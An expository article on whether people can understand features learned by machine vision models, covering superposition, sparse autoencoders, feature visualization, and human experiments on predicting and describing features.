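# Whether humans can understand the features learned by machine perception systems

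## What a learned feature is, and what counts as understanding one

A machine perception system is a computer program that takes raw sensor data, such as the pixels of a photograph, and outputs a judgement about what is there. The best-known kind is the image classifier, which assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as traffic light or mud turtle. To get from the pixels to a class, the program calculates many thousands of intermediate numbers, each of which rises when certain patterns occur in the image. These patterns are the system's features. The system acquires them through an automatic learning procedure, without anyone choosing them, so anyone who wants to know what they are has to investigate the finished system.

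Whether people can understand such features matters in practice. Vision models are already used in clinical decision support and autonomous driving, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) points out that users in these settings often need to know what a model is responding to. The answer also depends on what "understand" means, because a person can grasp a pattern in several ways, and success in one may tell us little about the others.

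### From pixels to activations

A computer stores a colour photograph as an array of numbers. A common working size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Image classifiers are now almost always neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those in the layer before. The smallest part of a layer is the unit, or neuron. Many networks repeat one unit's calculation at every position in the image, and the full set of repeats is called a channel. A unit's activation is the number it computes for a given input, and a high number means a strong response.

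The arithmetic is simple. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, took apart an image classifier named InceptionV1, in which every unit multiplies the activations of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + constant)

Suppose a unit in the first layer has a weight of +1 on one pixel, −1 on its right-hand neighbour, and a constant of zero. If the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right one 0.2, the activation is 0.7. If the brightnesses are swapped, the sum is −0.7, which the unit changes to 0. Two equally bright pixels also give 0. This unit is an edge detector, but only for edges with the bright side on the left.

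Later layers compute the same sums on activations instead of pixels, so they respond to arrangements of simpler patterns. InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Their weights on earlier, cruder curve detectors form a five-by-five grid. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights lie along a curve in that grid, so the sum is large when small pieces of curve line up. Pieces with the opposite orientation have negative weights. Deeper in the network, a unit for cars has positive weights on wheels at the bottom of the area it covers and on car windows at the top. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into square patches and compute a list of activations for each patch, and each layer mixes information between patches. Most of their computation is still weighted sums, and the same account of features applies.

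In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton contrast an older approach, in which people design both the symbols and the rules of inference by hand, with one in which the machine learns its representations from data. In the second approach, designers choose the layout of the network and a rule for adjusting its weights, but not the weights themselves. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training starts from random weights. The program processes a labelled photograph, compares its output with the correct label, and shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with more photographs, often more than a million. Edge and wheel detectors emerge because they help reduce the error.

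This procedure doesn't favour patterns that people have words for. Olah and colleagues found a family of units that puzzled them at first. The units turned out to respond to a pattern the researchers had not anticipated, in which fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. In retrospect they considered the pattern simple, and useful for finding the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background.

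### Features as directions

Some units have more than one feature. The curve detectors come close to having one each, but InceptionV1 also contains a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues could find no common property behind the three. They also traced how such mixtures arise. One layer has a unit for cars, and the next layer spreads the car pattern over several units that mostly respond to dogs, instead of having its own car unit.

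For this reason researchers also look at combinations of units. In a layer with two units, the activations for an image are a pair of numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow on paper. A layer with 768 units gives an arrow in 768 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion between the units' activations, and a feature's activation measures how far the arrow extends along the feature's direction. A single unit is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write a layer's activations as a sum in which each feature present contributes its strength multiplied by its direction. The network may compute a feature's strength from the pixels in a very complicated way, but the features' contributions are then simply added. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some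 settings and fails in others.

If features are directions, a layer can hold more features than it has units, which is called superposition. Only two directions on a sheet of paper can be at right angles to each other, though any number can point different ways. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But when one feature is active, it also produces a faint response along the directions that overlap with its own. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this trade-off with a very small network that had to pass five features through two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was rarely present, it stored more than two, since rare features seldom interfere with each other. Superposition would explain the cat-and-car unit,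 although Barez and colleagues caution that units of this kind can also arise without it, and that it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

Researchers use the word "feature" for different things, including single neurons, directions and the nodes of larger circuits (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of representation between the vehicle (the thing inside the system that responds) and the content (the condition outside that it stands for). Using "feature" for both the pattern and the quantity that responds to it is usually harmless. It matters more whether a feature has to be interpretable. Barez and colleagues use the word for representations that correspond to a "human-interpretable concept", although their definition of a concept allows for ones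 with no natural human description. If features had to be interpretable, the definition would settle whether people can understand them. So the word has to mean any pattern in the input to which some internal quantity of a trained system responds, whether or not anyone can make sense of it.

### Recovering directions with a sparse autoencoder

Superposition leaves an investigator with a problem. The activations of the units are there to read off, but the directions are not marked. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, and each direction in the set is a candidate feature. With the letters simplified, the two equations that Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*,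 give for vision models are:

z = σ(W(a − b) + c)

â = Dz + b

Here *a* is the list of activations, for instance those of one image patch. The first equation produces the sparse code *z*, which has one entry per candidate feature. Each row of the matrix *W* measures how strongly one candidate is present, *b* and *c* are constants that shift the zero points, and the function σ sets negative values to zero, so most entries of *z* are zero. The second equation multiplies each direction, a column of *D*, by its entry in *z* and adds the results to give the reconstructed activations *â*.

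Training adjusts the matrices and constants to keep both the squared difference between *a* and *â* and the sum of the entries in *z* small. If the sum weren't kept small, the autoencoder could use a little of every direction for every image, and the code would be no easier to read than the original activations. Some versions enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the largest few entries. Colin and colleagues used one of these, with at most 38 features active for any one patch. For most of their models, it had 7,680 candidate features, ten times the number of units.

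A toy example shows the equations at work. Let two units carry three features, with directions 120 degrees apart (figures rounded; activations may be negative here):

| Feature | Direction |
| --- | --- |
| cat face | (1, 0) |
| car front | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| brick wall | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Neither unit responds to only one feature, and the first responds to all three. Suppose training has found the three directions, the rows of *W* are those same directions, and *b* and *c* are zero. An image patch with a car front at strength 2 gives the activations (−1, 1.73). Multiplying these by the rows of *W* gives −1 for the cat face, 2 for the car front and −1 for the brick wall. The function σ sets the negative values to zero, so the code is (0, 2, 0). Multiplying the car-front direction by 2 then restores (−1, 1.73) exactly.

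If a patch contains both a cat face and a car front, each at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features at half their strength. If all three features are present at strength 1, their directions cancel, so the activations are (0, 0) and the code is empty. The method depends on features being rare enough that few occur together.

The equations do not measure whether people understand a direction, so a direction can be good for rebuilding activations without matching anything a person would recognize, as Chiaburu and colleagues stress. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that other sets of directions are possible.

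### What a person gets to look at

A direction is a list of several hundred numbers, and people can't understand it by looking at the numbers. They have to rely on indirect evidence, which for images comes in three common forms. Colin and colleagues showed participants all three side by side.

The simplest is a set of real photographs. A researcher runs a large collection through the network, ranks the images by how strongly they activate the feature, and displays some from the top. Colin and colleagues displayed nine. These images show what the feature responds to in practice, but they also contain much else. If the strongest responses all come from photographs of sledge dogs, the feature could be responding to the dogs, the harnesses or the snow.

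A heatmap narrows this down by marking where in each photograph the response comes from. One way to make one is to cover random parts of the image many times and record how the activation changes. Regions are marked hot if covering them lowers the activation. If the hot region is on the dog's flank, it is still unclear whether the colour, the outline or the texture of the fur matters.

The third form is feature visualization, an image that a computer synthesizes to make the chosen unit or feature respond as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains the procedure. The program starts from random noise, calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the activation, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats. The process resembles training, except that it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Everything in the final image is there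 because it raised the activation, which helps separate what causes the response from what merely tends to accompany it in photographs.

Without constraints, the procedure produces fine texture that strongly activates the unit but resembles nothing in the world. Practitioners therefore penalize fine detail, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps so that only patterns that survive these changes remain, or use a second model trained on photographs to make the image look like one. Stronger constraints produce more natural pictures, but make it harder to tell what came from the feature and what came from the constraint.

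A single synthesized image can also show only part of what a feature responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose image contained two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the program had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better guess. The photographs that strongly activated the unit supported this guess, and they included a spoon whose surface happened to look like dog fur. Experiments are needed to find out how well people can understand features from this kind of evidence.

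### Four senses of understanding

Colin and colleagues test two abilities separately, predicting where a feature will respond in a new image and describing what it represents. They note that a feature may respond in predictable places and yet defy description, or be easy to name and hard to point to. Two further things that people mean by understanding a pattern go beyond both. That makes four:

- **Prediction.** The person can tell whether and where the feature will respond to an input they have not seen before, without running the network.
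- **Description.** The person can state what the pattern is, and the statement is true.
- **Perception.** The person picks up the same pattern with their own senses, at once, without reading an instrument or working it out.
- **Experience.** The person has the conscious experience that goes with perceiving the pattern.

An invented case helps distinguish the four senses of understanding. A security firm issues a box with a lens and a dial. The lens admits only the infrared radiation that objects at everyday temperatures give off, which the human eye cannot see. A trained network turns the image into a single number, which the dial displays. The number rises when a warm patch with a sharp outline stands against a cooler background. Ines, who operates the box, knows none of this. She always reads the dial correctly, so she always knows the activation, but that alone is not understanding in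 any of the four senses.

After some weeks she starts writing down her guesses before she switches the box on. She predicts that people, boiling kettles and cars that have just pulled in will move the needle, and that shop windows and cars parked since the previous day will not. She is nearly always right. When asked what the box detects, she says it detects things that are alive or have recently been running. This is wrong, because a boulder that has been in the sun all afternoon will move the needle at dusk. She can predict what the needle will do without being able to describe correctly what the box detects. She doesn't notice her mistake because there are no boulders on her rounds. If there were, she might learn to expect them to move the needle too, from their resemblance to earlier cases, and still be unable to say what the cases had in common. How strongly successful predictions support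 a description therefore depends on the range of inputs tested.

Then a technician tells her how the box works, and she can describe the feature correctly. The wall across the street still looks the same to her. She knows that a warm patch on it would move the needle, but she can't see whether there is one, so she has to reason from what she knows about chimneys and sunlight, or go and touch the wall. She can describe the feature without perceiving it, and she can't always predict the box's response either. If she is shown a closed metal cabinet that may or may not have a motor running inside, she can only guess whether the needle will move.

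The firm next gives her goggles that turn the infrared image into a visible one, with warm areas in orange and cool ones in blue. At first she has to translate the colours into warm and cool, but after a few days she just sees the warm outline and sorts scenes much as the box does. She still experiences the warm areas as orange, though. If some animal senses infrared directly, and there is something it is like for the animal to do so, the goggles have not given her that experience.

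Someone may object that Ines sees only a picture of the pattern. That objection would not apply if the goggles were replaced with an implant that produces no sensation. Looking at the wall, she could immediately and correctly say where the warm patch is, but she would feel nothing and could not explain how she knows. If this is perception, it is perception without experience. A philosopher who holds that perception is conscious by definition would call it something else, but there would still be a difference between picking up a pattern and experiencing it.

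Meeting a later item on the list doesn't guarantee meeting the earlier ones. An animal with an infrared sense, for example, might have the experience but be unable to describe anything. The list also doesn't assume that the machine has experiences. Few people would suppose that the box does, and if it doesn't, Ines's lack of infrared experience doesn't mean she is missing something the box has. She lacks the experience that a being who consciously perceived infrared would have, and people disagree about whether that leaves her ignorant of any fact about the *feature*.

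The four also differ in how one could check for them. An experimenter can compare the accuracy of predictions with chance. One way to judge a description is to see whether a second person can predict the responses from it alone. Perception can be checked with discrimination tests that give the participant no dial to read and no time to reason. Experience has no comparable score, because Ines could give the same answers with the goggles as with the implant, and only her own report would distinguish the two.

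## Testing whether people can predict what a feature responds to

Prediction is the easiest kind of understanding to test, because anyone can get the correct answer by running the network. An experimenter shows someone evidence about a feature, asks how it will respond to a new image, and checks the guess against the activation. The methods come from psychophysics, a branch of psychology in which researchers infer what people perceive or grasp from their choices on controlled stimuli. Most of the experiments use a forced choice, in which the participant must pick from a fixed set of answers. Someone guessing between two answers will be right half the time, so a score reliably above 50% suggests knowledge of the feature, although it is hard to establish that the participant really has that knowledge.

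### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that later studies copied. The experiment used channels of InceptionV1. In each trial, the participant saw two photographs, called query images, in the middle of the screen. One activated the channel very strongly and the other very weakly. Nine reference images with extremely high activations appeared on one side, and nine with extremely low activations appeared on the other. The participant clicked on the query image that seemed to belong with the high-activation references, and learned after every trial whether the choice was right.

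Borowski and colleagues measured how much synthesized feature visualizations help, using photographs as a comparison. Ten participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as reference images and 82% with synthesized images, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants using the same layout chose correctly in 91% of trials with photographs and 72% with synthesized images. People who knew neural networks well did no better than people who didn't, and channels picked for being easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

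These scores are closer to an upper limit than to an average, because the researchers took the query images from the two ends of the activation range so that participants could do as well as possible. They warn that the results may not carry over to less extreme images. The easy channels tended to have clear object parts or shapes in their reference images, while the hard ones had very diverse images or patterns that matched no human concept. Yet participants often picked the right image when the researchers could not see how, and the researchers wrote that "the reasons for this are unclear to us". Participants may have grasped something that nobody could put into words, or they may have found a way to answer without grasping the feature.

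### Larger networks and less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task on 767 units from nine networks. They had some reason to expect larger networks and datasets to make units easier to interpret, because networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people, and a network with more units has less need to store its features in superposition. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. Crowd workers gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the checks for attention and comprehension.

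With photographs as reference images, participants were right about 80% of the time whichever network the units came from. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old by then. Photographs again helped more than synthesized images wherever the researchers tested both. They concluded that scale does not make units easier to understand. However, they had chosen the number of units to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two networks, the size they considered relevant in practice, so they could have missed a smaller gain. They also could not test the largest vision model of the time, because its developers had not released the weights.

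The figure of 80% depends heavily on the choice of images. For each unit, the reference images came from the 180 photographs that activated it most, and the query images from the next 20, out of roughly 1.28 million in the training set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks with less extreme query images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, where some 12,800 other photographs activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as reference images, and almost to chance with synthesized ones. With photographs, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people had found easy with the most extreme images were not reliably easy with less extreme ones.

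This question might be unfair if a unit responds to one pattern at the top of its range and another lower down, because reference images from the top can't prepare people for the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly, which suggested to them that the harder query images belonged to the same regime as the easy ones. This check is weaker than it looks, because a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars could also produce a single smooth hump if its responses to the two overlapped in strength. So the fall in performance may show that people do not understand the features, or that single units are a poor choice of feature. In either case, these reference images do not let people predict what the unit does over most of its range.

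### Single units against learned directions

If mixtures are part of the problem, people should do better with directions that separate the patterns. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 80 units in each of two older networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each unit, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to break down the whole layer's activations on those photographs into ten directions. This method does the same job as a sparse autoencoder but allows no negative numbers. They matched each unit with the direction that was most often the strongest across its 300 photographs. Each participant then did the forced-choice task with either units or directions. The revised version of March 2026 reports three experiments. The researchers recruited 481 people, of whom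 392 successfully completed an experiment.

| Network | Weak reference images | Correct with units | Correct with directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | as in the original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third rows use matching because Colin and colleagues noticed a flaw in the original task. If the weak reference images include monkeys and one of the query images shows a monkey, a participant can rule that image out and pick the other without knowing what the strong images have in common. The researchers therefore looked for weak reference images from the same categories as the strong ones. With this change, the lead of directions over units on ResNet50 grew from about 5 points to 9. After inspecting the trials, the researchers judged that they had only partly removed the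 problem.

So people find at least this kind of direction easier to understand than units. Each direction came from 300 photographs that all strongly activated the same unit. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better or worse with directions learned from all of a layer's activity.

Comparisons between networks also depend on whether participants are tested on units or directions. There was no detectable difference between ResNet50 and VGG16 with units, but ResNet50 was ahead by 3.6 points with directions, probably because it spreads its features over more units. Colin and colleagues measured this spread with a score that is 1 if a direction coincides with a single unit and 0 if it draws on all units equally. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. A test on single units therefore puts ResNet50 at a disadvantage because of how it stores features, even if the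 features themselves are easier to recognize.

### Removing the informative images

Two years later, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how often participants could answer correctly by elimination alone. They reused two of the nine networks from 2023, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weak reference images but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs give almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have been right 50% of the time. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 51.3 to 55.9).

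The original experiment could not have revealed this, because when Borowski and colleagues tested people without reference images, they removed both the strong and the weak set. Without the weak images, participants could not rule out a monkey. However, some participants said afterwards that the weak images had been important to their decisions.

The baseline differs between networks, which is a problem for the earlier rankings. Zimmermann and colleagues had measured about 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ResNet-50's baseline is also 6.4 points higher. As Colin and colleagues point out, subtracting each network's baseline reverses the order, since ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26.

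Another common way to correct for guessing is to divide people's improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement possible. By this measure the two networks are nearly equal, at 57.5% for ResNet-50 (23 out of 40 points) and 56.9% for ViT-B/32 (26.4 out of 46.4). The control therefore shows that raw scores can't determine which network is more understandable, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is. The finding that scale brings no gain is also less secure, because nobody has measured baselines for the other seven networks and a falling baseline could have masked a real improvement.

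The drop in accuracy at the 99th percentile comes from comparing each network with itself, so differences between the networks' baselines don't affect it. But when the query images are less extreme, the weak one probably looks less like the weak reference images, which also makes it harder to answer by elimination. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from elimination rather than knowledge of the features.

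### Clicking on the feature

Colin and colleagues did not ask participants to choose between two images, so participants could not take the shortcut of ruling out the wrong one. Instead, they studied a synthesized image, nine photographs and the matching heatmaps, then saw one new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature was.

The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised models, trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained on very large collections to serve as a base for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. To pick comparable features, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and found the three features that contributed most to each model's classification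 of it. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features. They left out features that were active on more than a tenth of all image patches. A pilot had shown that testing many features briefly gives a steadier average than testing a few thoroughly, so they tested many. The results can therefore be used to compare models but reveal little about any one feature.

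The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph, which the participant doesn't see. Let *p* be the percentile of the heatmap value at the clicked point, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *m* be the percentile at which the mean value of the heatmap lies. Then the localizability score *s* is:

s = 0.5 − 0.5 × (m − p) / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

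Suppose the mean lies at percentile 0.7. A click at percentile 0.85 is halfway between the mean and the hottest point, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.75. A click at 0.35 is halfway between the mean and the coldest point, so it scores 0.25. The formula is needed because raw percentiles would treat features unequally. If a feature responds to a small spot, the mean may lie at percentile 0.9, and a click at 0.85 has missed the spot and scores 0.47. If half the image is warm, the mean lies near 0.5, and a click at the same percentile scores 0.85.

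A click on a point of average activation scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues describe this as the level of chance, but it isn't quite what random clicking would average. A random click is equally likely to land at any activation percentile, so it scores 0.25 on average if it lands below the mean and 0.75 if it lands above. If the mean is at the 70th percentile, random clicking therefore averages 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.40, and if the mean is at the 90th, it averages only 0.30. Random clicks score lowest when a feature is confined to a small area, so models with such features get no unearned advantage from the formula.

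Without any evidence, however, people would probably click on the main object rather than at random. The features in this study mattered for recognizing what was in a photograph, so many of them presumably respond to that object, and a participant who always clicked on it might do rather well. Having people click without first seeing the evidence would test this. The researchers had removed the informative images from the forced-choice task for a similar reason, but they report no such control for their own clicking task. If supervised models respond to the labelled object more often than foundation models do, as their training would encourage, clicking on it by default would also favour the supervised models in the comparison.

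### Describing the feature

In a separate task, participants saw the same evidence for about 300 features per model, wrote a one-sentence description of each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across the two tasks, 377 people passed the checks and gave 13,400 usable responses, including nearly 4,500 descriptions.

Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To measure plausibility, they cut a small square from each of the nine photographs around the point where the feature responded most strongly, then used CLIP, a model that can compare images with text, to rate how well the description fitted the squares. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature score 0.19 on average, on a scale that runs only from 0.13 to 0.35. To measure agreement, they used a language model to rate how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Low agreement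 with low confidence suggests that the feature is ambiguous, while low plausibility with high confidence suggests that people have misread it.

Neither measure compares a description with the feature itself. Plausibility tests whether the words fit the images that activate the feature most, which the researchers call a practical proxy. Another weakness is that CLIP produces the scores and is also one of the six models under test, so the researchers rescored everything with six other image-and-text models. With all six, the supervised ViT-B still scored higher than all four foundation models, and SigLIP came last.

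### How the six models compare

The table gives the median localizability, plausibility and agreement for each model, and the average confidence. In the "rescored" column, the same clicks are judged against heatmaps from a different method.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Rescored | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | supervised | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
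| ViT-S | supervised | 0.803 | 0.692 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | foundation | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 0.796 | 0.724 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People can evidently find and describe many of these features. The median localizability scores are all well above 0.5, and the median plausibility scores are all above 0.19, the score for a mismatched description. Models that score well on one task also tend to score well on the other, although the tasks have little in common. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure a stable property of the models.

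They also conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size. ViT-B, the only supervised model of that size in the study, leads all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement, and with this many trials the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But the smaller ViT-S is barely ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability. With the other kind of heatmap, ViT-S fell behind both, and ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The general claim about two ways of training models therefore rests mostly on one network. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) report the same gap in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, but all three also worked on the larger study, so this is not an independent replication.

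Overall, people's confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Earlier researchers have treated DINOv2 as a model of interpretable features, but Colin and colleagues suggest caution about that. A person's impression of having understood a feature is probably weak evidence that they have.

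### What makes a model's features easier

Of the properties that Colin and colleagues examined, locality had the strongest connection with interpretability. A feature is local if its response is confined to a small part of the image. They measured this with the same formula that had served to compare directions with single units, now applied to the *n* pixels of a heatmap:

H = (√n − A / B) / (√n − 1)

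*A* is the sum of the pixel values, and *B* is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels with values 1, 1, 1 and 1, *A* is 4 and *B* is 2, so *H* is 0. With values 4, 0, 0 and 0, *A* and *B* are both 4, so *H* is 1. With two equal positive values and two zeros, *H* is 0.59. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

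Localized features are probably easier to predict because people can see which small area to look at, whereas a diffuse response leaves them to work out what large regions have in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored much better on localizability than DINOv2.

Zimmermann and colleagues had tested nearly the same idea on their units and found no reliable connection between how concentrated a unit's response was and how well people predicted it. This doesn't strictly contradict the 2026 result, because it concerns single units rather than directions, and people who only have to choose between two images don't need to know where in the image the response comes from. The 2026 correlations are also between averages for whole models, so they could hold even if local features were no easier to predict than diffuse ones within each model. Testing the nearly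 6,000 features individually would be more informative, although few trials per feature would make the results noisy.

The other connection was with human judgements of similarity. In one large dataset, people saw three objects and picked the odd one out, which shows how they group things into broad categories. The more closely a model's internal similarities matched these judgements, the more interpretable its features were, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.85. On a second dataset of broad comparisons, such as whether a buffalo is closer to a spider or to grass, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant. Interpretability was not clearly related to whether a model matched people's finer distinctions, for instance between two species of butterfly, or relied on the same parts of the image as people do. So a model may use the same parts of an image as people and still encode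 them in a way that people can't follow. Colin and colleagues suggest training models for locality and on human judgements to make their features easier to understand.

With only six models, though, even a large correlation is weak evidence. The researchers report correlations of 0.84 and 0.85 as significant, which matches the common approximation, but an exact test of a rank correlation on six items requires about 0.89 at the usual 5% level. They also tried more than thirty combinations of properties and measures, so chance alone would produce one or two significant results on average. The correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility is hard to dismiss as chance, but the connection with human categories could well disappear in a larger sample. The researchers also note that locality and human-like categories may go together in these models, in which case six models can't show which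 of them matters.

### Whether capable models are harder to understand

The small sample causes more trouble where Colin and colleagues found nothing. They compared the interpretability scores with three kinds of performance:

| Task | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying photographs | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Labelling every pixel | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
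| Telling which regions belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

None of these correlations is significant, and the researchers conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. The correlations for grouping regions are consistent with that conclusion. Those for classification and pixel labelling are all negative and fairly large, as would be expected if more capable models were harder to understand. For a correlation of −0.48 among six models, the approximate 95% confidence interval is −0.93 to +0.54, so more capable models could be much harder to understand or moderately easier. If the true correlation were −0.6, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five.

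DINOv3 is better evidence than the correlations. It is among the most capable of the six models and among the easiest foundation models to interpret, so any trade-off between capability and interpretability isn't strict. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no link across nine networks between classification accuracy and people's scores with photographs, but the shifting baseline affects those scores. Nobody yet knows whether better vision models tend to have features that are harder to predict.

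Colin and colleagues suggest that the gap between ViT-B and the foundation models may exist because the foundation models have developed "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but are hard for people to understand. This would be important if true, but other explanations fit the data at least as well.

Participants may have had trouble with the features of CLIP and DINOv2 because those features are diffuse. A person could understand a feature for overcast light or a crowded street and still have trouble clicking on it. The choice of features may also explain the difficulty. The researchers selected those that mattered for sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories, a task that resembles the training of supervised models more than that of foundation models. Other tasks would have led them to different features of CLIP or DINOv2, which people might have found easier.

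The sparse autoencoders could also have distorted the comparison. When the researchers retrained them from a different random start, only about half the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a close counterpart in the new set, compared with 80% for ViT-B. But when they counted only the features that recurred, no model's localizability changed by more than 0.033, and both supervised models stayed ahead of all four foundation models. The autoencoders' instability is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The experiments tested neither of the two things needed to show that a feature is superhuman: that it helps a model do something people can't do, and that people fail to grasp it even with good evidence and enough practice.

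### Predicting from a correlate

People can predict a feature's responses well while being wrong about what causes them, as Ines did with her infrared box. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs it responds to most strongly will nearly all show birds, with beaks, claws and blue sky. A participant who concludes that the unit detects birds will choose the correct query image nearly every time, because she is predicting from a correlate, something that usually accompanies the true cause of the response.

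Clicking exposes some mistakes about what a feature responds to. Suppose the feature responds to feathers. A participant who thinks it responds to blue sky will click above the bird and score badly, but one who thinks it responds to the whole bird will click on the feathered body and score well. The task can separate patterns that occur in different places, but not a bird from its plumage, or the colour of the plumage from its texture. It also assumes that the feature is somewhere in the photograph, so it doesn't test whether people can tell when the feature will be absent.

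The label "birds" may be good enough for predicting the response to ordinary photographs, but it fails with a feather boa or a plucked chicken. A stricter test would include such cases, or ask people to predict how changing an image affects the activation. In 2021, according to Colin and colleagues' comparison of units and directions, some of the researchers behind the original forced-choice task asked people to predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit. Synthesized images are supposed to isolate what causes the response, but they improved the predictions only a little more than photographs did.

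It is also possible that many participants in the forced-choice task formed no idea of the feature and picked the query image that looked most like the strong reference images. Software that only compares how similar the images look produces scores that correlate strongly with people's. This shows that resemblance is enough for much of the task, though not that people rely on it. Someone who does rely on it can predict correctly as long as the query images look like the reference images. That would help explain why accuracy fell so steeply at the 99th percentile, where the resemblance is presumably weaker than at the extreme.

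## Naming a feature, and how a convincing name can be wrong

Someone who predicts a feature's responses by resemblance can't easily pass on what she has learned unless she names the feature. If she says it responds to tree branches, a colleague who has never seen the evidence can predict its responses too. But a sparse autoencoder may have more than ten thousand candidate features, too many for people to describe one at a time, so researchers increasingly use software to name them. The resulting names often sound right, but checking them takes some work.

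### How features get their names

Network Dissection, an early method from 2017, starts from a fixed list of concepts that people have labelled in images. As Chiaburu and colleagues explain, it measures how closely a unit's activations align with each concept. The best match can then serve as the unit's name, but the name can only come from the list. InceptionV1's detectors for the border between fine detail and a smooth area would have been given the name of the nearest listed concept, or no name.

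MILAN (2022) does without a list. It searches for a phrase that is much more probable for the image regions where the unit is active than it is in general:

score = log( P(phrase | regions) / P(phrase) )

A phrase like "an object" suits almost any region, so the two probabilities are nearly equal and the score is close to zero. CLIP-Dissect (2023) again uses a list, but the user chooses it. A model trained on images and text does the matching, so nobody has to label any images.

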